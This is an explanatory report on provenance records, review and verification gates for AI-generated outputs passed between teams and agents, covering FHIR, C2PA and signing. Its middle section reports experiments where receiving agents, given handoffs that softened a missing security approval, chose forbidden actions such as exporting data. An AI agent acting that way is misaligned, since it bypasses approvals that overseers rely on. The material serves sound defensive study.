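Rejection alone is also weak evidence that a claim is bad. Of the 102 rejected claims, 46 (45%) were good. A claim that fails one review should usually get the status "disputed", with the reviewer's reason, so that someone can settle the dispute before the sender withdraws the claim.

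### Why a second reviewer may add little

If a second reviewer has the same catch rate and makes mistakes independently of the first, they catch 70% of the 24 remaining errors, which leaves about seven and lowers the error rate from 2.7% to 0.9%. People who ask for a second review usually have this calculation in mind.

But the 24 remaining errors are the ones the first reviewer missed, and they may have been hard to see for a reason that also applies to the second reviewer. Two people who read the same summary without opening the questionnaire will both miss a date that the AI system copied wrongly. The table assumes that the second reviewer also rejects 5% of the remaining good claims.

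| Second reviewer | Errors left | Claims passed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 898 | 2.7% |
| Catches 70% of what the first missed | 7.2 | 837.5 | 0.9% |
| Catches 20% of what the first missed | 19.2 | 849.5 | 2.3% |
| Catches nothing the first missed | 24 | 854.3 | 2.8% |

In the last row, the second review removes 44 good claims and no bad ones, so the same 24 errors make up a slightly larger share of what is left. A record showing two passed reviews would still look more reassuring than one showing a single review.

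The figures above assume that a claim must pass both reviews. A team could instead reject a claim only if both reviewers object, which would cut the number of good claims lost from about 90 to about two. But two independent reviewers would then catch only 49% of the errors, and 4.3% of the passed claims would be wrong, a higher share than after a single review.

According to Hackaday, kernel developers run several leading models on each patch to filter out invented findings. Keeping only the findings on which the models agree should reduce false alarms, but may also discard a real bug that only one model found. It would also leave in any error that all the models share. The programming experiment by Kaddour and colleagues suggests this could happen, since its three models agreed on most of their predictions and were usually wrong when they agreed.

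A second review is most useful when it uses different evidence or a different method from the first. For the certificate, one person could compare the summary with the supplier's files while another searches the issuing body's register. Their entries should say who checked what, because each may otherwise assume that the other has covered the rest, as the two law firms did. Dividing the work also makes better use of reviewers' limited time.

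### How a requirement becomes a caveat

Even when a reviewer records a serious problem correctly, a later handoff can make it seem less serious. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, published in August 2026, examines how this happens to blockers. In one example, an employee wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline. The reviewing agent notes that external sharing requires a security review and that the approval is missing. The handoff then describes the approval as a formality that someone will complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but requests that the summary be sent anyway.

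The approval appears at every step, but its effect on the next action has changed. A program that searched the handoff for the word "approval" would have found it and might not have flagged a problem.

The main experiment had 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. Each episode was an invented office task with a fixed set of permissions, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log, and had three stages:

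1. A reviewing agent with the full policy record identified the blocker.
2. A model wrote a handoff in a form that the researchers had chosen.
3. A receiving agent, which couldn't see the policy record, picked an action from a list.

The reviewing agent identified the blocker correctly in every episode, so any later failure came from the handoff or from how the receiver used it. The researchers counted a blocker as deactivated if the handoff no longer made the action depend on resolving it. The table shows several of the forms they tested. Each row covers 72 or 120 episodes, except the first, which pools all the direct controls.

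| What happened to the blocker in the handoff | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Left for the receiver to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeatedly described as low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Shortened over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Set beside a similar past approval | 38.3% | 24.2% |
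| Shortened, but with its fields kept | 27.8% | 0% |

Forbidden actions were most common in this table when the handoff left the approval for the receiver to sort out. These handoffs turned a named person's duty into an optional check assigned to nobody in particular. Other handoffs fitted the blocker into a plan, including one that presented removing sensitive details from a document as enough preparation for sharing it, although the approval was still missing.

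Shortening the text damaged more blockers than anything else. Keeping the fields while shortening it reduced the damage from 97.2% to 27.8%, and no agent then chose a forbidden action. This is some of the best evidence that a structured record protects a blocker better than free-form prose.

In a separate test of shortening, a light summary deactivated 25% of blockers but led to no forbidden actions, so a team that judged its handoffs only by the final result would have seen nothing wrong. An ordinary two-step summary deactivated every blocker, and agents chose the forbidden action in 54.2% of episodes.

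### Four fields for a blocker

The researchers describe a blocker with four fields. For the payroll order, procurement could fill them in as follows:

- **Stop status:** do not release the order.
- **Prerequisite:** written confirmation that the payroll service runs in the data centre named on the certificate.
- **Owner:** the supplier's security officer, who must provide the confirmation.
- **Fallback:** keep the current payroll service and ask the supplier to hold its price.

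To test whether these fields could restore a blocker, the researchers sent 64 handoffs from the unrepaired group to each of two receiving models, for 128 runs per version.

| Fields added to the handoff | Receiver recognised the blocker | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| All except stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except prerequisite | 90.6% | 0.0% |
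| All except owner | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| All except fallback | 91.4% | 0.0% |

Adding all four fields cut forbidden actions from 109 of 128 runs to none. The stop status seems to have contributed most. In another test with newly written handoffs, adding only the stop status reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the prerequisite left them at 73.4%. A receiver told that security approval is missing apparently also needs to be told that this means it should stop.

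However, keeping only the stop status would be a mistake. The experiment ended with the receiver's next action, so it couldn't measure whether anyone later resolved the blocker. Someone who knows only that an order is on hold still has to find out why, whom to ask and what to do in the meantime.

The repair changed more than the wording, because adding a field also updated the handoff's status flags and adding the fallback replaced the recommended action. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from giving the receiver a safe action to copy, and the figures don't distinguish this from improvement due to a better understanding of the blocker.

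### Repairing the record or checking permission

The study also tested leaving the handoff unchanged and instructing the receiver to check for visible authorisation before acting. With the same 64 handoffs and the same two models, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% of runs to 1.6%, or two runs in 128. A stricter instruction, a supplied permission result and an instruction to request human approval each reduced them to zero.

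On this evidence, a permission check stops the next action about as well as a repaired record does, and it may be easier to introduce because the receiving team can add it without the sender's help. But 95.3% of the blockers in the handoffs were still deactivated afterwards. If the receiver stops safely and then forwards the same text to a third agent that doesn't make the check, that agent has the original problem. This is a reasonable inference, since the study didn't follow the handoffs that far. It also didn't test the two remedies together.

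The experiment shows how a weakened handoff can affect an obedient receiving agent, but none of its percentages can be used to estimate how common such handoffs or agents are in a company. The tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions. The researchers also told the receiving agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. An agent that followed this instruction would proceed whenever a requirement had turned into a caveat, so the 85.2% partly reflects the instruction. The model writing the handoff was also often working under a condition designed to weaken the blocker.

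Results also varied widely between models. Across all forms of handoff in the main experiment, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while one version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro did so in 58.3% of episodes. Software did most of the scoring. Five other models judged 240 handoffs without knowing how they had been produced, and they largely agreed with the software on whether a blocker was still in force. They agreed with it much less on whether the handoff had preserved the owner, so the figures for that field are the least certain.

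A permission check also works only if there is a relevant permission to look up. The purchase-approval program could confirm that procurement may place an order of this size and that the budget covers it, but it could not find out from any list of permissions that the question about the data centre is still open.

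## Keeping the record attached to the output

Before procurement's sentence about March 2027 reaches the purchase-approval program, someone may save the summary in another format, copy one line into a slide or paste it into an email. Any of these steps can separate the text from its record.

### Where the record can go

A sender can store the record inside the file, as a camera does when it writes the date into a photo. The sender can also put the record in a companion file sent with the output, or in a registry, a database where the receiver looks it up by an identifier.

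| What someone does | Record inside the file | Companion file | Registry and identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converts the file | Disappears unless the converter copies it | Survives, but describes the old file | Survives if the identifier is in the visible text |
| Takes an excerpt | Usually stays in the original | Stays behind unless someone attaches it | Survives if the excerpt includes the identifier |
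| Pastes the text into an email | Disappears | Stays behind unless someone attaches it | Survives if the pasted text includes the identifier |

The registry works best, but only if the identifier is next to the claim, as in "valid until March 2027 [PR-147.1]". An identifier on the cover page is lost when someone copies a paragraph. The registry also has to be running when the receiver needs it, and a receiver in another organisation may not have access. The other two kinds of record work offline.

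A sensible arrangement is to print a short identifier beside each important claim, keep the full record in a registry, and send a copy of the record with the output to anyone who can't reach the registry. An open blocker should also appear in the visible text, since losing it could do the most harm.

For images, a watermark, a pattern hidden in the picture itself, can replace a printed identifier. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a watermark holds less information than a full record but can survive long enough to lead a viewer to a full record stored elsewhere.

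An identifier can also end up on the wrong output. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that moving a watermark from one image to another is difficult but possible, and that a detector would then find a valid identifier belonging to a different image. With text, anyone can type "[PR-147.1]" after any sentence, so the record has to identify the exact text it describes.

### Binding a record to one version

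Binding means tying a record to one exact version of an output so that a change to either can be detected. It takes four steps:

1. **Compute a hash of the output.** Procurement's software puts the text through a function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into a code of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code. Changing 2027 to 2021 gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.
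2. **Put the hash in the record**, next to the source, confidence and review status.
3. **Sign the record.** The software calculates a signature from the record and a private key that only procurement holds.
4. **Verify on receipt.** The security team's software uses procurement's public key, which anyone may have, to test whether the signature fits the record. It then computes the hash of the text it received and compares it with the one in the record.

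In symbols, let h be the hash function, x the output and r the record, which contains h(x). The sender computes the signature

s = sign(private key, r).

A receiver who gets a text x′, a record r′ and a signature s accepts the binding only if

verify(public key, r′, s) is true and h(x′) equals the hash in r′.

The signature test detects a change to the record, and the hash comparison detects a change to the text. Both are needed because someone could put a properly signed record that has no hash next to a different summary, or change the text and replace an unsigned hash to match.

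Hashes are also sensitive to changes that don't matter. If an email program turns straight quotation marks into curly ones, the hash changes and the receiver gets a warning, although the meaning is the same. One remedy is to store a separate hash for each claim, computed after removing the formatting. The sender and receiver then have to remove formatting in exactly the same way.

A record stored inside a file can't contain the hash of the whole file, because adding the hash would change the file. The hash has to skip part of the file, and an attacker may be able to change that part unnoticed. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises the C2PA standard for media files because software that follows it can detect changes outside an "exclusion range" but not within it. The paper argues that a sound system should detect a change to any bit of the file, including metadata that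 doesn't belong to C2PA.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with procurement's key vouched for this record, and the hash ties the record to one version of the text. Neither shows that the certificate is valid until March 2027. The signature would still be valid if procurement had left the data-centre question out of the record. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* describes the same limit for pictures, where verification can't reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene is real.

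C2PA's cryptography can show that nobody has altered signed metadata since the signing, but not that the information was accurate when signed. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) goes further, saying the cryptography can provide assurance that the information is accurate. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* says that promotional material and some advocates of C2PA have overstated what it delivers, so the public may trust it more than it deserves.

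A signature also can't show which agent signed an output if several agents share the same key. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 21.9% of organisations treat AI agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software.

The entry that names the model has a similar weakness. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card, the usual document describing a model, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one described. A signed entry stating which model wrote the summary shows only that procurement made that claim.

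### Edits after a review

Binding the record to the output lets software cancel a review automatically when the text changes. Each review entry should contain the hash of the version the reviewer saw. When somebody opens the document, software compares that hash with the current text's hash. If they differ, the current version counts as unreviewed, and the old entry remains in the history.

Suppose a security analyst checks the expiry date on 5 June. The next day, a colleague trying to help changes the sentence to "The supplier's security certificate is valid for the payroll service until March 2027." Nobody has checked that the certificate is valid for the payroll service. A stamp at the top of the page would still read "reviewed", but the hash would no longer match.

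If one hash covers the whole document, correcting a typo invalidates the check of every claim. In a summary with 60 claims that each took two minutes to check, that would undo two hours of work. If each claim has its own hash, the correction invalidates only the check of the claim it changes.

An approval needs the stricter rule because an edit elsewhere in the document can change what a sentence means. If someone adds the heading "Certificates that cover all our services", the sentence about March 2027 keeps its hash but now means something different. The safest policy is to let checks of individual claims stand while their wording is unchanged, and to cancel any approval of the whole document after any edit. The approver can then review the change and quickly renew the approval if the change doesn't matter. This policy is a design judgement, not an experimental result.

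### AI Transparency on FHIR: a label and a fuller record

Health care has one of the most detailed designs for attaching such records to data. The standards organisation HL7 publishes FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health information. FHIR divides information into units called resources, such as a laboratory result or a care plan. HL7's guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* describes how to mark resources that an AI system has produced or changed, at two levels.

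At the light level, a resource carries the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted") in a security field at the top. Every kind of resource has this field, so a receiving program can check it without searching further. The code shows only that AI was involved, not how much it contributed, which model was used or whether a clinician reviewed the result.

The fuller level is a provenance record, which can identify the AI system, its model card, the prompts, the patient data it received, the time, and the person who verified the output. Both levels can apply to a whole resource or to single elements. In one of the guide's examples, a diagnostic report has labels only on its conclusion and its code. A receiver that doesn't accept AI conclusions can drop those two elements and keep the rest of the report.

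An earlier HL7 draft strongly recommended the label but did not require it, because labels might have adverse effects in some uses. The current text makes the label mandatory and leaves the provenance record optional. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) describes a meeting where John Moehrke, who helped write the guide, explained that the label is mandatory because a receiving program would otherwise have to search for a provenance record every time.

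Because only the label is mandatory, a missing provenance record does not show whether AI was involved, and HL7 forbids receivers to conclude that it was not. A missing label is informative only if the producing system follows the guide. HL7 describes the labels as declarations by that system and leaves the detection of undeclared AI out of scope. Since the ballot draft, HL7 has added a way to record how certain an AI inference is, so the guide now covers confidence as well as source and review.

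The guide was not yet a settled standard in late 2026, so anyone who builds on it should expect further changes. In May, HL7's page for the ballot draft still stated that no official version existed. In August, the team was still working through comments and had not ruled out another ballot. By late November, the copy on HL7's build server was labeled "STU 1" (standard for trial use), but it carried a notice that it was "not an authorized publication" and changed regularly.

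Malte Sussdorff, an engineer at the software company cognovis, told the August meeting that his version was already running in two German medical practices with about ten doctors. Software turns speech into text and masks patients' identities, and a language model then suggests entries for the patient's file. After the doctor approves them, the system saves them with a provenance record. Sussdorff was adding the label so that the screen could show an "AI assisted" mark beside each affected field, with the full record one click away. This is his own account, and he did not report any measurement of whether doctors use the information.

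The guide doesn't explain how to record a chain of AI systems, which is a serious gap for handoffs. Gino Canessa of Microsoft pointed out at the same meeting that transcription, extraction and form-filling would each need their own provenance record. Sussdorff's team already does something like this by saving the transcript as a separate resource with its own record before the next model processes it.

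### Sending a correction after the copies

Lineage is useful after a mistake is found because it can be followed forwards as well as backwards. HL7 gives the example of an AI system that turns a PDF of laboratory results into patient data. If the PDF is later found to be unreliable, a reviewer can search for every provenance record that lists it as an input and use those records to find the resources the AI created. The same search works for a faulty model or prompt.

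The search only identifies data that may need review, and some of it may well be correct. It also works only if somebody recorded the provenance, which the guide leaves optional. The label alone can't help because it doesn't identify the model or the input.

If a doctor then used the faulty laboratory data to write a care plan, the plan's record might list the data but not the PDF. The reviewer would have to repeat the search with each affected resource as the input until no new ones appeared.

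In the certificate example, the supplier might correct its questionnaire on 9 June. Procurement and finance filed the old version under different names, so a search by name would find only one team's summary. A search by hash would find both if the two files are identical, because a file's name doesn't affect its hash.

Finding the affected outputs is easier than reaching everyone who has a copy. Suppose procurement sends its summary to three teams, each passes it to three more people, and each of those passes it to another three. There are then 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 copies. If a correction takes the same route and each person forwards it 80% of the time, procurement included, the expected number of receivers it reaches is

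3 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.8² + 27 × 0.8³ ≈ 22,

or 56% of the copies. If each receiver instead looks up the identifier in the registry before using the claim, and remembers to do so 80% of the time, about 31 of the 39 will see the correction. One careless colleague near the start of the chain no longer cuts off everyone further along.

This works only if procurement keeps the old entry when it withdraws the claim. Somebody may look up the identifier a year later, and it should lead to the word "withdrawn", the reason and the corrected version.

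### C2PA Content Credentials: what platforms keep

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for putting signed records, known publicly as Content Credentials, inside media files. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard's basic unit, the manifest, as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. Leica sold the first consumer camera with the feature in October 2023, and image generators now attach manifests to their output.

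Screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove the manifest, a weakness listed in the left-hand column of the earlier table. In a Washington Post test, reprinted by the AI Incident Database, reporters posted a video with Content Credentials to several social platforms. None kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

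More recent figures measure whether platforms show a label on AI content, which is slightly different from what the earlier figures measured. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos to five platforms that had promised to label them. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* dates this study to March 2026.

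| Platform | AI content that received a label |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

An earlier Indicator audit found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts (33%). The newer results don't necessarily show an improvement, because the outcome depended on the tool that made the content and the device used to upload it.

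An image can lack a label even when its record is intact. IPTC, which maintains metadata standards for news media, reports that Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta AI marks its images in a field from IPTC's standard, and the other platforms were apparently not reading that field. OpenAI and Google use C2PA manifests instead. Companies that exchange records therefore need to agree on a format as well as on keeping the record attached.

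The recipient needs to check the signature even when the output carries a visible mark. *Media Integrity and Authentication* notes that anyone can paste the Content Credentials logo onto a picture, just as anyone can type "verified" at the top of a report.

Honest users often remove manifests by accident, so a missing manifest doesn't show where a picture came from. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* explains that treating missing metadata as suspicious is reasonable only if all content, human or synthetic, normally has it. The paper adds that this assumes a fairly stable, centralised setting in which nobody is trying to cheat. The public internet is not like that, but a single company's internal systems come much closer. If the company requires a record on every handoff, a missing one becomes a reason for suspicion.

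### Signed build records for software

Software developers have an advantage over photographers here because code usually stays in systems that preserve files exactly. They already sign statements, called attestations, about the steps that produced a piece of software, and in-toto is a format for these statements. SLSA is a framework for describing how a program was built and protecting that process against tampering. A typical record identifies the finished file by its hash and lists the system that built it and the materials used.

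A build record does not normally show whether AI wrote the code or who judged it acceptable. The TODO Group, a network of people who manage companies' use of open-source software, discussed a possible extension at a meeting on 30 June 2026. The example was OpenFab, an experimental open-source project that works as follows:

1. It turns a request in ordinary language into a specification that software can check.
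2. It writes or changes the code and runs the checks.
3. If the checks pass, it produces a signed record of how the code came about.
4. A set number of people, such as two out of three named reviewers, must approve the change before it becomes part of the project.

The approval requirement prevents anyone from merging their own change without someone else seeing it, and the approvals become part of the evidence. The signed record stays with the code when it moves to another hosting service, and a receiver can verify it offline. The TODO Group also points out that running the same prompt twice may produce different code, so an auditor can't check the work by rerunning the prompt and has to rely on evidence saved at the time.

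The meeting was a demonstration of OpenFab, not an evaluation. Because OpenFab writes both the specification and the code, code based on a misunderstood request could pass every check and receive a valid signature, and only the human reviewers could notice the mistake. The TODO Group itself lists the extra work for developers and maintainers as an open question.

### Why software should copy the record

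When AI agents pass work to one another with the record in the prompt, and each agent must return it with the answer, a model may damage the record, as Cao and Dou's experiment showed. Even a model that copied the record perfectly 99% of the time would get it through 20 handoffs intact only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82).

A signature exposes these errors because changing even one character makes verification fail. But a failed check doesn't restore the original record, so the next agent still has to work without it. Letting an agent sign a record it has rewritten would be worse. If it had changed "not estimated" to "90%", the invented figure would pass verification.

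Ordinary software can copy a record exactly at almost no cost. A safer arrangement divides the work like this:

- The software that runs the agents stores the record outside the conversation and gives the model a copy to read.
- The model writes its new text and lists the identifiers of the claims it used.
- The software creates a new record for the new text, links it to the earlier ones, and carries over every open blocker.
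- Only a named person, or a program with the authority to do so, can lift a blocker or change a review status.

The model's list of identifiers remains a weak point, because a model may use a claim without listing it. The software can instead carry over the blockers from everything the model received. This will sometimes stop unrelated work, but a person can clear those cases quickly, so it is safer than losing a blocker that nobody can then act on.

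### The privacy cost of prompts and inputs

Including prompts and source documents makes a record more useful but riskier to share. A prompt about a patient may contain a diagnosis, and the payroll supplier's questionnaire may name its security staff. If the record is inside the file, everyone who receives the file also gets these details, including a customer who is forwarded it a year later. HL7 warns that prompts and other inputs may contain patient data and advises organisations to protect them accordingly.

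Storing less is one way to reduce the risk. In one HL7 scenario, an AI system prepares a temporary analysis before a patient's appointment, and the patient's file keeps only the clinician's final report. The provenance record lists the information the AI used for that report. A separate audit log, which fewer people need to see, shows everything the system searched and any access it was refused.

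Another way is to keep the prompt in a protected log and put only its identifier in the record. This also helps with corrections. HL7 notes that a prompt stored separately can be searched directly, whereas a copy inside each provenance record can be found only by examining that record.

Hashing private information does not reliably hide it. If a record contains the hash of a date of birth, an outsider can hash every date in the past 100 years, about 36,500 in all, and find the match almost instantly with a computer. The sender can prevent this by adding a long, secret random value to the date before hashing it.

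Deleting old prompts protects privacy but limits later investigations. If procurement deletes a prompt after a year but keeps its identifier, it can still find every summary the prompt produced but can no longer find out what was wrong with the wording. How long to keep prompts depends on how long people will rely on the output and on any legal duty to keep or delete such data.

### A complete record for the certificate

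Procurement could send this record with the supplier's certificate claim on 3 June. All the details are invented, and the right-hand column shows who or what supplied each entry.

| Entry | Content | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Record | PR-147, for version 2 of the supplier summary | Software |
| Claim | PR-147.1: "The supplier's security certificate is valid until March 2027." | AI system |
| Hash of the claim | SHA-256, 7c1e…a90d (shortened) | Software |
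| Produced by | Model A, version 4.2, on 2 June 2026; the buyer corrected the spelling on 3 June | Software |
| Instructions | Procurement's log, entry 88; access on request | Software |
| Material | Sales brochure, security questionnaire, scan of the certificate | Software |
| Evidence | Questionnaire, answer 14, written by the supplier's staff | Buyer |
| Confidence | 80–95%, buyer's judgement, no track record; the last digit on the scan is blurred; the issuing body's register would settle it | Buyer |
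| Review status | Read by a person: buyer, 3 June, version 2, spelling and layout. Date compared with the scan, no clear result. Register not checked | Buyer |
| Blocker | Do not release the order. Needed: written confirmation that payroll runs in the data centre named on the certificate. Owner: the supplier's security officer. Until then: keep the current payroll service and ask the supplier to hold its price | Buyer |
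| Handed to | Security team, 3 June 2026 | Software |
| Corrections | Look up PR-147 before each use | Software |
| Signature | Procurement's key, covering all the entries above | Software |

The buyer has to fill in only four entries, and software can supply nearly everything else.

When the supplier's confirmation arrives, procurement adds a new signed entry to the registry that refers to PR-147, names the evidence and lifts the blocker. Nobody should edit the original record, because that would break its signature. Someone with only the old copy will hold the order a little longer than necessary, which does limited harm. An old copy is more dangerous after a withdrawal, because it makes the claim look better than it is. The security team should therefore always look up the current entry before relying on an approval, even if the copy in its inbox has a valid signature.

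## Checking the record before work is accepted

The purchase-approval program now receives record PR-147 along with the sentence about March 2027. If it still checks only that the expiry date is in the future, it will release the payroll order even though the record contains an open blocker. Somebody has to give the program rules for reading the record and for stopping when those rules aren't met.

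### The steps of a gate

When a gate can't accept an output, whether to check, return or hold it depends on who can solve the problem. If the receiver can solve it, for example by looking up a certificate, the receiver checks. If only the sender can, as when the record describes a different text, the gate returns the output. If the answer has to come from someone else, such as the supplier, the gate holds the output until the answer arrives.

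```
gate(output, record, use)
  1  if the signature or hash does not match:      RETURN
  2  get the current entry from the registry
     if the sender has withdrawn the claim:        RETURN
  3  for each empty field:
        use its weakest value (review status: "unreviewed")
  4  if an open blocker forbids this use:          HOLD
  5  for each claim that this use depends on:
        if the claim falls short of the rule for this use:
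           if the receiver can get the evidence:   CHECK
           otherwise:                              RETURN
  6  ACCEPT, for this use only
```

The rule in step 5 depends on what the receiver wants to do. Suppose the company releases an order only if the certificate's expiry date matches the issuing body's register and the supplier has confirmed the data centre in writing. For an internal list of certificates that expire in 2027, it accepts any date, provided that the list marks it as unverified. The same record then gets different results:

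| What arrives | Intended use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PR-147 as sent on 3 June | Internal list | Accept: the blocker forbids only the order |
| PR-147 as sent on 3 June | Release the order | Hold: the supplier has not confirmed the data centre |
| PR-147 after the supplier's confirmation | Release the order | Check: nobody has looked in the register |
| PR-147 after the confirmation and a match in the register | Release the order | Accept |
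| PR-147 with the sentence changed to "valid for the payroll service until March 2027" | Either | Return: the hash does not match |

The pseudocode stops at the first problem, which keeps it short but wastes time in practice. The security team would wait for the supplier's reply and only then learn that someone also has to search the register. A working gate should go through all the steps and report every problem at once.

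### A decision that the sender cannot ignore

Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, propose a similar procedure for AI agents. Something other than the agent that produced the work decides whether it passes, and the controlling software enforces the decision. Fixed rules run first because they need almost no computation, and a model judges only what has passed them. After a set number of rejections, the system declines to answer and names the level at which the work failed. A gate between teams could also limit rejections, with a named person taking over the case after, say, two returns.

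Afoud and Wu's pilot had 47 runs with a small model on five questions that each needed several searches. The versions without checks gave no answers in ten attempts and kept going until an outside limit stopped them. A version with checks and no planning step answered in eight of ten attempts and declined to answer in the other two. Fixed rules made eight of the nine corrections. The pilot is tiny, and it didn't separate the effect of the checks from that of other controls on the agent's loop. Afoud and Wu also note that a fixed rule misses any error it wasn't written to catch, as the approval program does when it tests only the date.

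Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, show why the decision has to be binding. They planted a false claim in teams of AI agents and screened the messages between them. The screen released supported claims, blocked contradicted ones and handled unknown ones according to a policy. When the researchers kept the screening but removed its ability to block or undo anything, only 3.1% of runs ended free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no screening. That version also used nearly five times as many tokens.

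### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a claim is wrong, L the loss if someone acts on a wrong claim, d the share of errors that a check detects, and C the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is pL. With one, the receiver pays C and still loses L whenever the check misses an error, which comes to C + p(1 − d)L. The check is worthwhile if the second amount is smaller:

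C + p(1 − d)L < pL, which simplifies to C < p × d × L.

Suppose a check costs $60 and detects 70% of errors, and a wrong claim costs $2,000.

| Error probability | Expected loss without a check | Expected cost with a check | Loss the check prevents | Worth $60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $160 | $108 | $112 | Yes |
| 2% | $40 | $72 | $28 | No |

The break-even chance of an error is 60 / (0.70 × 2,000), or about 4.3%. Procurement put the chance that the certificate date is right at 80–95%, which implies a 5–20% chance of an error. That whole range is above the break-even point, so the security team should check the date. Procurement's estimate has no track record, but the answer would change only if the estimate were too pessimistic and the true chance of an error were below 4.3%.

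Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive the same rule with one more factor, because an error made after a check can spoil work that the check corrected. If the next step goes wrong 10% of the time, the $112 shrinks to about $101. They tested their mathematical model on simulated data, not on working systems.

A better check is also worth using only if the additional losses it prevents exceed its extra cost. Suppose a $200 check detects 95% of errors and a $60 check detects 70%. At an error rate of 8%, the $200 check prevents $40 more in losses but costs $140 more, so the $60 check is the better choice. Xie and colleagues measured a similar trade-off. Their lightest setting kept the false claim out of the final output in 89% of runs and their strictest in 94%, but the strictest used 57,610 tokens per usable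 result, compared with 21,227 for the lightest.

Wrong rejections raise costs because the sender has to redo good work. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* by dividing the cost of each attempt by the share of attempts that pass. In the earlier review example, 898 of 1,000 claims passed, so each accepted claim would take about 1.11 attempts, and a $60 check would cost about $67 per accepted claim.

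The rule works for losses that a company can price and survive. If the law requires a check, or if one error could ruin the company or injure somebody, the rule for that use should require the check.

### Why a blank counts as "unreviewed"

Accepting work with a blank review status more readily than work honestly marked "unreviewed" would encourage senders to leave the field empty. If both lead to the same result, senders who have checked something have a reason to record it, and blanks will increasingly come from people who checked nothing.

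The checking rule supports the same policy even when some blanks hide a real review. In the earlier example, a review cut the error rate from 8% to 2.7%. If a share s of the outputs with a blank field had in fact passed such a review, their average error rate would be

8% − 5.3s percentage points.

This stays above the 4.3% break-even point unless s is more than about 70%. The receiver should therefore check outputs whose review status is blank unless it has good evidence that most of them were reviewed.

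Other fields need their own weakest value: "unknown" for the source, "not estimated" for confidence, and "nobody has looked" (not "none") for blockers. The gate should also record that it supplied these values. Otherwise a later receiver may think procurement stated "unreviewed" when procurement stated nothing.

A weak value in the record doesn't have to stop the work. For example, the rule for internal lists can allow an unreviewed summary, since that may be good enough for that use. This way, a forgotten field doesn't always cause a delay.

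### The hallucination-snowball study

The checking rule applies to one handoff at a time, but an output may pass through several. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested where in a chain of handoffs the checks should go.

Singh and Pawar built a chain of four AI agents that answers questions about companies' financial filings. A researcher agent extracts figures, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the results into a short report, and a reviewer checks whether the report is consistent. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text. The 140 questions came from FinanceBench, a public collection with known answers. They planted 346 errors in the researcher's output, two or three per question. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points.

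In one illustration, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, and the writer attributes that increase to supply-chain disruptions. The reviewer has no filings to check the report against and approves it.

Two detectors examined the text after each agent had worked on it. GPT-4o checked for suspicious claims without access to the correct answers, and a program compared the numbers with reference values.

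| Text examined | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the number program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

In the final text, both detectors missed the same 82 errors (23.7%). Singh and Pawar attribute the decline to how the agents transform numbers. Anyone can compare a raw figure with the filing, but a growth rate has to be recalculated first, and a sentence about "cost headwinds" may contain nothing to recalculate.

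Part of the decline may be harmless, because the percentages are shares of all 346 errors and an error that the writer left out would count as one the detectors missed. This probably happened quite often, since 39.3% of the errors disappeared even with no checks in place when the researchers later ran the chain with another model.

Singh and Pawar also asked four other models to find the errors in the researcher's text, where the errors should be easiest to see. Detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5. Depending on the model, they found 71–98% of the wrong percentages but only 49–86% of the wrong dollar amounts. Without the filing, a model can only flag figures that look implausible, and a large company's costs can be wrong by billions and still look normal.

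To test gate placement, Singh and Pawar ran the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash in three arrangements. The gates used a number-matching program that marked wrong values and added an instruction for the next agent to correct them.

| Result | No check | One check at the end | A gate at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
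| Errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

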